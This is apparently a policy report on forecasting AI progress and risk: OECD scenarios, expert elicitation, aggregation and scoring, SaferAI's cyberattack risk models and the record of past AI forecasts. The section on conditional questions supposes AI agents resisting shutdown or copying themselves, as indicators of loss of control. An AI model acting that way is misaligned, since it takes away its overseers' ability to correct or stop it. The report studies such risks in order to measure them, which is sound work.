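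The OECD's four scenarios are hard to use in budget decisions because they have no probabilities attached. Suppose a retraining programme costs £100 million and would save £1 billion, but only if AI progress accelerates. On average, the programme is worth the money if that scenario has more than a 10% chance, but the OECD does not estimate the chance. A ministry can look for a policy that works tolerably in all four scenarios, but it may not find one it can afford. In practice, officials will supply their own probabilities, perhaps by treating the four as equally likely or by choosing one near the middle. These unstated estimates are probably worse than ones the OECD could have published with a wide range and an explanation.

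An easier improvement would be to list results that should make readers take one scenario more seriously and another less. The OECD's descriptions are specific enough for this. For instance, METR could measure whether AI can complete "tasks that take people a month".

### Comparing the scenarios with 2026

Ten months after the report came out, its first scenario fits the evidence worst. In that scenario, AI hits fundamental limits after 2025 and capabilities are largely unchanged in 2030. But at the start of 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, with 50% success, and by November that had risen to as much as 27 hours. According to Cotra, the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress could still stall in 2027, but AI would then level off well above the level in the OECD's scenario.

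The second scenario also fits imperfectly, because progress on software with checkable results clearly did not slow. But part of its pathway fits rather well. The OECD imagined reasoning systems that generalise less well than developers hoped, and the November results on judgement and Naam's figures from inside companies are consistent with this.

Progress on METR's tasks is ahead of the third scenario. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) by about September 2027. Even with the old seven-month doubling time, it would reach that length by mid-2028. These dates are for 50% success on tidy software tasks, while the OECD was describing many kinds of professional work, done with high autonomy and involving other people.

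The fourth scenario depends heavily on AI helping to build better AI. In November, METR published an assessment of this at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This is the best evidence so far that the fourth scenario has begun, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

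If AI makes research twice as fast but the speedup does not grow, the doubling time halves and then stays constant, which is closer to the third scenario at a higher speed. The fourth scenario becomes much more likely if each improvement speeds up the next by at least as much as it was itself sped up. METR could look for this by repeating the assessment every six months.

None of the four scenarios describes 2026 very well, because each assumes that most abilities improve together. AI advanced very quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer and much more slowly where people have to judge it. If that continues to 2030, a country might have more software than it can use while its courts, schools and ministries work much as they did in 2025. The OECD should add this as a fifth scenario, since a labour ministry would prepare for it differently. The ministry would need to help programmers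 within a year or two, but could take longer to plan for managers and teachers.

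## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

The OECD's scenarios come without probabilities, so a ministry that needs probabilities has to get them elsewhere. For harms with no past cases to count, it usually has to ask experts. The typical procedure has seven steps: write a question that events can settle, choose a panel, collect estimates privately, have the experts exchange reasons, let them revise their estimates, combine the results, and score them once the answer is known.

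### Writing a question that events can settle

A forecasting question should be worded so that people can later agree on the answer. "Will AI cause a major cyberattack by 2028?" is a poor question because people could argue for years about what counts as "major", or whether AI "caused" an attack in which criminals used a chatbot to write the emails. A better question is "Before 1 January 2029, will a national cybersecurity agency state publicly that an AI agent carried out most steps of an attack that cost its victims more than $100 million?" To test a question, organisers can invent a few news stories from 2029, ask two colleagues to answer the question from each story, and reword it if they disagree.

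Some questions have no official source that could settle them, such as whether an AI agent "deliberately" deceived its developer. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to settle them by its own judgement. Forecasters would then know who will decide, although the questions would still be vague.

Writing and settling good questions also takes a lot of work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 varied questions and settled them several months later. With a system like this, an assessment could ask hundreds of short-term questions instead of ten, which matters for scoring.

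### Choosing a panel and collecting estimates

A large panel of like-minded experts is often not much more accurate than a small one. Suppose half the variance in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as having read the same papers. The average of 100 such experts' estimates is then about as accurate as the average from two experts whose errors are unrelated. An organiser with ten AI safety researchers would probably gain more by adding an insurer and a police investigator than by adding ten more safety researchers.

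The oldest structured method is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. Panels can also be large because nobody has to meet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts. But Delphi is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that three rounds take three to four months, about as long as METR's time horizons now take to double.

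The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is similar to Delphi but shorter. Each expert first gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see each other's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator and privately estimate again. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the organisers checked the estimates once the events had occurred. The organisers of an AI assessment could check estimates about software flaws or fraud reports in the same way, but not estimates about pandemics.

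The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts by their answers to test questions rather than by seniority. Each expert gives ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time, for quantities the organisers already know or soon will. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the answer about 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges contain only four of ten answers, the method gives that expert little or no weight, since a well-calibrated expert would do so badly less than once in 5,000 tries. Test questions that resemble the question being assessed are hard to find. Accuracy about last year's ransomware payments is some evidence of judgement about next year's, but much weaker evidence of judgement about loss of control.

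In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of roughly 7%. Anyone who has better information can profit by trading, and prices can react to a new AI model within minutes. Markets do worse on unlikely, distant events. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe by 2036 costs 3 cents and a trader thinks it is worth nothing. Betting against it ties up 97 cents for ten years to earn 3 cents, a return of about 0.3% a year, so the price may stay too high. Markets are also unsuited to estimating the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on the contract.

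The IDEA protocol seems the best default for a yearly AI assessment because it takes only weeks and catches misunderstandings. Organisers could add Cooke's weights where good test questions exist, and look at prediction market prices for well-defined events in the next year or two.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose four experts put the probability of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Their mean is 7% and their median is 3.5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 3.9%. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The organiser converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the four together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability.

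| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 7% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% | 12% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean, while one extremely low estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The median ignores both extremes, which helps if an outlier misread the question but loses the best estimate if only the outlier understood it.

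The choice of method hardly matters when experts roughly agree on a probability near 50%. For estimates of 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, all three methods give about 47.5%. The choice matters for rare harms, where experts' estimates can differ by a factor of 20. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the chance of disaster exceeds 5%, policymakers would buy it if they used the mean of the original four estimates, but not if they used either of the other two methods.

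No method is best for every panel. The mean makes sense if each expert has a different model of the world and any of the four might be right. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts broadly share a model but hold different pieces of evidence. Organisers should choose the method before they see the estimates, since otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they want. They should also publish every estimate so that readers can try the other methods.

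### Scoring the forecasts

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Evaluators average the score over many questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 if the event does not happen and a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. The difference is only 0.0024, although a fivefold difference in the probability of a catastrophe could justify a completely different budget. If the event does happen, the scores are about 0.98 and 0.90. One such event cancels the advantage the 1% forecaster gained over the 5% forecaster from about 32 events that didn't happen.

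Telling these forecasters apart therefore takes many questions. Over 100 unrelated questions on which 1% is the correct probability, the 5% forecaster would score at least as well as the 1% forecaster about 8% of the time. There aren't 100 comparable questions about AI catastrophes to score. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but it also separates the forecasters only slightly when the events they forecast don't occur.

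Organisers can score experts on frequent, short-term events and assume that the skill carries over to rare ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* favours another option, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody will settle for decades. But it also rewards them for predicting an error that the whole group shares, so the resulting forecasts are only as good as the group's judgement.

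### Finding the question that would change minds

Conditional questions, which have the form "if X happens by 2027, how likely is Y?", can show which observations would narrow a disagreement. In an invented example, a worried expert puts the chance of a severe loss of control by 2035 at 30% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. The organiser asks both about an indicator, namely whether, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will keep running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down.

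| | Worried expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the indicator | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of loss of control if it happens | 45% | 26% |
| Chance of loss of control if it does not | 20% | 1% |

These figures have to be consistent with each other. For the worried expert, 40% of 45% plus 60% of 20% equals 30%. If someone's figures are inconsistent, the facilitator can ask which one they want to change.

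The two experts are now 28 percentage points apart. They expect the indicator to narrow that gap to 19 points by the end of 2027, whichever way it turns out, so it is worth watching. If both said that an AI system winning a famous science prize would leave their estimates unchanged, an assessor could ignore the prize for this purpose, however widely it was reported. An indicator is also of little use if everyone is already sure how it will turn out.

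In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding early indicators of AI risk by asking experts to draw simple networks of linked questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then invited the public to forecast the four most informative near-term indicators of whether AI would nearly wipe out humanity before 2100. An indicator that would change the views of people concerned about AI risk may not change those of sceptics. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group's most important questions tended to be about research on aligning AI, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. An assessment that tracked only one group's questions would miss evidence that matters to the other.

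Conditional questions also let experts estimate the risks in a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. For example, experts who disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate may still agree on how dangerous acceleration would be. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, forecasters estimated risks under specific scenarios for AI progress.

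A conditional probability does not show that X causes Y. For example, AI may be more advanced in worlds where agents resist shutdown, and that alone could make loss of control more likely in those worlds. A law that prevented agents from resisting shutdown might then barely reduce the danger. To estimate a law's effect, the organiser has to ask experts directly what the law would change.

### Breaking a harm into steps

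"How much will AI-assisted ransomware cost next year?" is hard to answer in one go. A risk model splits it into smaller questions and combines the answers. Suppose 200 criminal groups could attack a certain kind of company, 10% of them try each year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected yearly loss is:

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50 million

The expected loss rises to $80 million if AI raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, and to $200 million if AI raises it to 20%.

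Because the model multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result. The input with the widest plausible range in relative terms can therefore change the result the most. The table starts from the $80 million case and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 150 to 300 | $60 million to $120 million |
| Share that try | 8% to 12% | $64 million to $96 million |
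| Success rate | 5% to 20% | $50 million to $200 million |
| Loss per success | $30 million to $80 million | $48 million to $128 million |

The success rate matters most here, so a government that can fund only one study should examine how much AI helps attackers succeed. But the ranges are themselves judgements, and the table doesn't cover cases outside them. If AI makes attacks so easy that 40% of groups try, the expected loss reaches $320 million even at an 8% success rate.

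The $80 million is also an average over many possible years. It corresponds to 1.6 successful attacks a year. At that rate, about one year in five would have none, so a year without a successful attack would not show that the model was wrong.

Treating linked steps as independent is the most dangerous mistake in such models. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all groups can do each one. If the steps were independent, about 3% of groups would complete the attack. But if the same skilled half can do every step, the figure is 50%. Organisers should therefore ask experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The same problem arises with safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three will fail once in 1,000 attacks if their failures are unrelated, but once in ten if they fail against the same attacks.

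Even a disputed model can be useful. SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that builds risk models for AI, gives an example from nuclear power in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic probability study of reactor accidents. The study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the commission partially rejected its findings. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events.

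### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI's pilot covered one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already tricked their way in try to create and deploy working malware. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%.

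Once experts have given a probability for each of several levels of difficulty, an assessor can use benchmark scores to estimate risk. The assessor tests a new model, finds the hardest puzzle it can solve and reads off the matching probability, using a curve to fill in the gaps between puzzles. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

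The pilot also had most of the usual problems of such exercises. Seven experts finished, and the organisers dropped two of them for misreading the question. Others asked how well defended the company was, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle once or every time. Several participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. This is a form of anchoring, in which an earlier number influences the next estimate. The 25% starting figure may have had a similar effect, although a good base rate ought to influence an estimate. Organisers could measure the effect of order by shuffling the puzzles for half the panel.

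The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. For a model that could solve a puzzle that had taken people about four hours, the three remaining members of one group ended at 55–60%, and the two in the other at 33%. The first group thought such a model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill. The second thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion. The final estimates may therefore partly reflect who happened to talk to whom, which nobody would have noticed if there had been only one group.

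In December 2025, SaferAI published a full method and applied it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, removes one of the pilot's ambiguities by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. It also describes a good way to test a reviewer. The organisers falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but any assessment could easily copy it.

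The second paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), splits each attack into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. It breaks down the chance of success further using a standard list of 14 attacker objectives, such as getting initial access. The organisers linked each input to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant, Cybench or BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws). Nine of the 43 experts invited made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five difficulty levels, in two rounds. The organisers then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to get a range for the total loss.

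Consulting human experts on one scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so SaferAI had an AI model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the AI estimate. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses. Expected losses fell in the other two, but partly because the AI estimates had unrealistically narrow ranges, so the fall is poor evidence that AI hinders those attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

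Lorenz and Fritz later found that an ambiguous question was one cause of disagreement between the human and AI panels on the ransomware scenario. When they reworded it and ran the AI panel again, the estimates became consistent. Rerunning an AI panel is much easier than reconvening nine human experts. But the AI panellists were overconfident. When they predicted checkable benchmark results, their plausible ranges contained the actual result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. AI panels are therefore better for finding bad questions than for replacing the experts.

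SaferAI asked experts how likely each step of an attack was to succeed if the previous one had, which avoids the worst error of treating the steps as independent. But its risk model still assumes that the number of attacks is unrelated to the damage per attack, and that defences stay the same. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic objected that a very profitable attack would attract more attackers, while heavy losses would make companies defend themselves better. The critic suggested showing experts the AI model and asking them directly to estimate total yearly damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one.

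The best approach is to ask experts about both the individual steps and the overall outcome, then investigate any large gap between the results. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes close to this by combining a stepwise model of self-spreading malware with a survey that asked about total damage. Both gave estimates of billions of dollars of extra damage a year if a quarter of moderately skilled attackers could develop the most powerful exploits. But the survey respondents could draw on an interim version of the report, so the two estimates were not independent and their agreement is weaker support. A better test would collect the direct estimates before sharing the report.

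SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists validation among the field's open questions. Ransomware attacks on small companies are a good place to start validating the models, because they happen often enough that researchers could use insurers' claims to check within a few years whether the estimates were roughly right.

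## How well forecasts about AI have done

Risk models like these may take years to validate, but forecasters have been making precise predictions about AI since at least 2022, and researchers can now check some whose dates have passed.

### The FrontierMath forecast

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported a forecast about FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the best score at 88%.

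The forecast looks badly wrong, but only if both reports refer to the same problems. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) asked the panel what the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 of the test would be by 1 January 2028 and by 1 January 2031. Bengio and colleagues called these problems "undergraduate-level", but only about a quarter of them are. Half need graduate training, and the last quarter need a specialist.

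The UN panel's chart covers Tiers 1 to 3, as the forecast did. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports almost the same result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. The model also scored 88% on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems that the forecast excluded.

However, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the test's problems and released a corrected version on 12 June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The corrections raised all scores, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The Decoder's figures are for the corrected version. On the original, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of just 50% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

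This matters because Murphy and colleagues had promised to use the original problems to settle the question if anyone changed them. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 58% on the original version, and the 75% forecast for 2030 could never have come true. Many of the errors were probably less serious. The experts seem to have greatly underestimated how quickly AI would learn to solve such problems, although the question is still formally open.

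### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The organisers put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people, each a superforecaster or a specialist in one of the subjects. By mid-2025, 38 had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened. It is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

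| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who had answered 50% to all four questions would have done better than either group. But the four mistakes are related. Language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, which probably explains most of the errors in the table.

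Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. For instance, they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend.

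The groups disagreed much more about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, while the median specialist put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks, so the more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either side of this dispute.

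### Forecasts made since 2025

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. They were not representative of experts, and they seemed especially likely to overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

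| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

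The test scores came out fairly close to the forecasts, with Cybench the main exception. Revenue was almost double the forecast, even though the forecasters were enthusiastic about AI. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

The AI Digest readers also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating the risk. But a company's rating depends partly on how cautious the company is, and OpenAI had called its biological safeguards precautionary. The result is better counted as a wrong forecast about OpenAI's behaviour, which leaves open whether the readers underestimated the danger.

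A forecast can be badly wrong about AI progress and still tell us little about harm. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about pandemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. They thought the yearly risk would be two to five times as high if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but a model had apparently done it by early 2025.

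The experts were wrong about the date by at least five years, and nobody knows whether they were right about the risk. Even if the risk did rise to 1.5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of ten years without such a pandemic, compared with 97% at the old rate, so a decade without one would hardly help to show which rate was correct. The experts also had to assume that a model that does well on a written test can help people in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that.

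In 2026, AI nearly reached a year-end forecast by LEAP's experts while the survey was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but at METR's latest doubling time, AI would reach that length around October 2026.

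The question from the February report's pilot study is still unresolved. AI forecasting specialists gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years of progress in two, which means progress three times as fast as in 2018–2024. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so progress on one kind of task is roughly twice as fast. That is short of the threefold speedup required, but it makes 20% look more sensible than 8%.

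### What the record supports

Since 2022, experts and superforecasters looking more than a year ahead have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. This pattern is strong enough for an assessor to take seriously, but it may not always hold, because most of the evidence comes from one period of very rapid progress and from questions about the same few abilities. Earlier researchers made the opposite mistake. For example, in 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

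Starting from the current trend, which few individual forecasters have beaten, is better than doubling every forecast to correct for the bias. Doubling would have made the AI Digest readers' estimate for FrontierMath much too high and their overestimate for SWE-bench worse. Anyone who predicts a slowdown should explain what will cause it.

There is much less evidence about how well forecasts of economic effects have done. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, but what customers pay these companies could grow quickly without much effect on jobs or national output. The LEAP forecasts on those subjects run to 2030. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by then. The same survey's median forecast is that a group of white-collar occupations will grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the previous trend.

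The result on work hours will be hard to interpret even in 2030. The organisers told the panel that AI was assisting with about 2% of work hours, but a revised version of the same study implied 4.1%. The panel's forecast of 18% is nine times the first figure and a little over four times the second. We can't tell whether the experts would have given a higher number if they had seen the revised estimate, or would have forecast about 18% either way.

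Forecasts about serious harms from AI have almost no track record. The 2022 tournament had many questions about unlikely disasters, and getting those right mostly meant giving low probabilities to things that didn't happen. Experts underestimated AI's mathematics scores, but that doesn't show they are also underestimating its dangers. Better AI may help defenders as well as attackers, and the readers who worried most about AI in 2025 greatly overestimated how much public concern would grow.

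We also can't tell from the tournament whether forecasters who are accurate over short periods are accurate over decades, because those decades have not yet passed. The organisers found that the accurate short-range forecasters don't share a particular view of extinction, but this doesn't show whether their long-range forecasts are accurate. The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether the best forecasters over three years are also the best over eight.

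The specialists' better results on the four AI questions are only weak evidence for trusting their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on those questions, including someone who thought that very capable AI would be perfectly safe. Superforecasters have since moved towards the specialists on AI's importance, though not necessarily on its dangers. Between 2025 and 2026, their average rating of how much AI will affect society by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts' did.

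Organisers can also misreport the forecasts they collect. The Forecasting Research Institute originally announced that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, so an expert could answer 23% and still be certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

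### Are extinction probabilities any use?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI such as 0.38% and 3%.

They argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts what people can do, for example by banning the release of open-weight models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. An expert estimate of a 3% risk doesn't meet that standard if the experts can't explain how they arrived at it. This seems right, but the principle applies to inaction too. A government that leaves a possible danger alone exposes people to it, and owes them reasons for thinking the danger is small.

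Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, as insurers do; calculating from well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth; and personal judgement. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and no accepted theory predicts when it would, so only judgement is left. In their view, putting a number on that judgement makes a guess look like a measurement.

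The best reply is that many estimates fall between a measurement and a guess. Assessors can break a path to catastrophe into steps and test some of them, such as whether agents resist shutdown or can copy themselves to other computers. Governments also rely on judgement when they plan for wars and financial crises. But this reply is much stronger for the early steps than for the last ones. There is no experiment on how a severe loss of control would lead to everyone's death, so the final estimate still depends heavily on intuition.

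Their next premise is that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare or unique events. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses almost no points under the usual scoring rules, so a good record on elections is little evidence that the same person's extinction forecasts are accurate. The tournament scores published a year later support this, since neither side was more accurate. A defender of the numbers can answer that an official doesn't have to decide which one is right. She can check whether a policy makes sense at both 0.38% and 3%, and many policies will. This is a good answer, but it means no longer claiming that either number is reliable.

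Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it, take part in surveys about it and spend months thinking of ways it could happen. This is plausible, but selection can also make estimates too low. People who think AI is dangerous may refuse to work at AI companies, which would make surveys of company staff too optimistic. And when forecasters have been wrong about AI's abilities, they have mostly underestimated them. We can't tell from this whether 3% is too high or too low, so the last premise is the weakest of the four. The argument doesn't depend on it, since an estimate can be useless for policy without being biased.

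Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that are worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, including when the risk is negligible. They are right that no law should depend on whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 2%, but that isn't a reason for officials to ignore forecasts about AI. Questions that events will settle within a few years, such as whether an agent will evade shutdown for a week, don't have the problems they describe, because people can check the answers and learn whom to trust. Narayanan himself co-wrote the LEAP study, which consists mostly of such questions.

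The one modest use of the extinction estimates is to show that people who have spent months thinking about the subject and arguing with each other still differ by a factor of eight. An assessment should report that disagreement and the reasons on each side, but not the average.

### AI systems as forecasters

Since human forecasters are slow, expensive and often wrong about AI, organisers might ask AI systems for forecasts instead. The main comparison of the two is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It has "dataset" questions, about things like share prices, and "market" questions from forecasting websites and prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi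 AI was the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the 2026 questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the institute's superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas its own teams discuss and revise theirs. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its point about teams is fair.

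Copying market prices is a bigger problem. In an earlier ForecastBench test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the organisers had shown it. Copying a price is a good way to be accurate, but it gives an assessor no new information. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of those with enough results had scored worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests, so these results are not a reason to prefer superforecasters on questions that already have a market.

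Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the outdated comparison by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In its tournament from January to April 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with the best automated forecasters (bots) on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

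The difference in 2026 was too small to be statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots might still be somewhat worse. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Good Judgment's article cites Metaculus as showing that professionals win "by a large margin", which was true of some earlier tournaments but not of this one.

Much of a bot's skill comes from the software around the model, which searches for news, splits up the question and combines several answers. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that this software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If that is right, a ministry that just types its question into a chatbot will get a much worse forecast than the bots in these tournaments produce.

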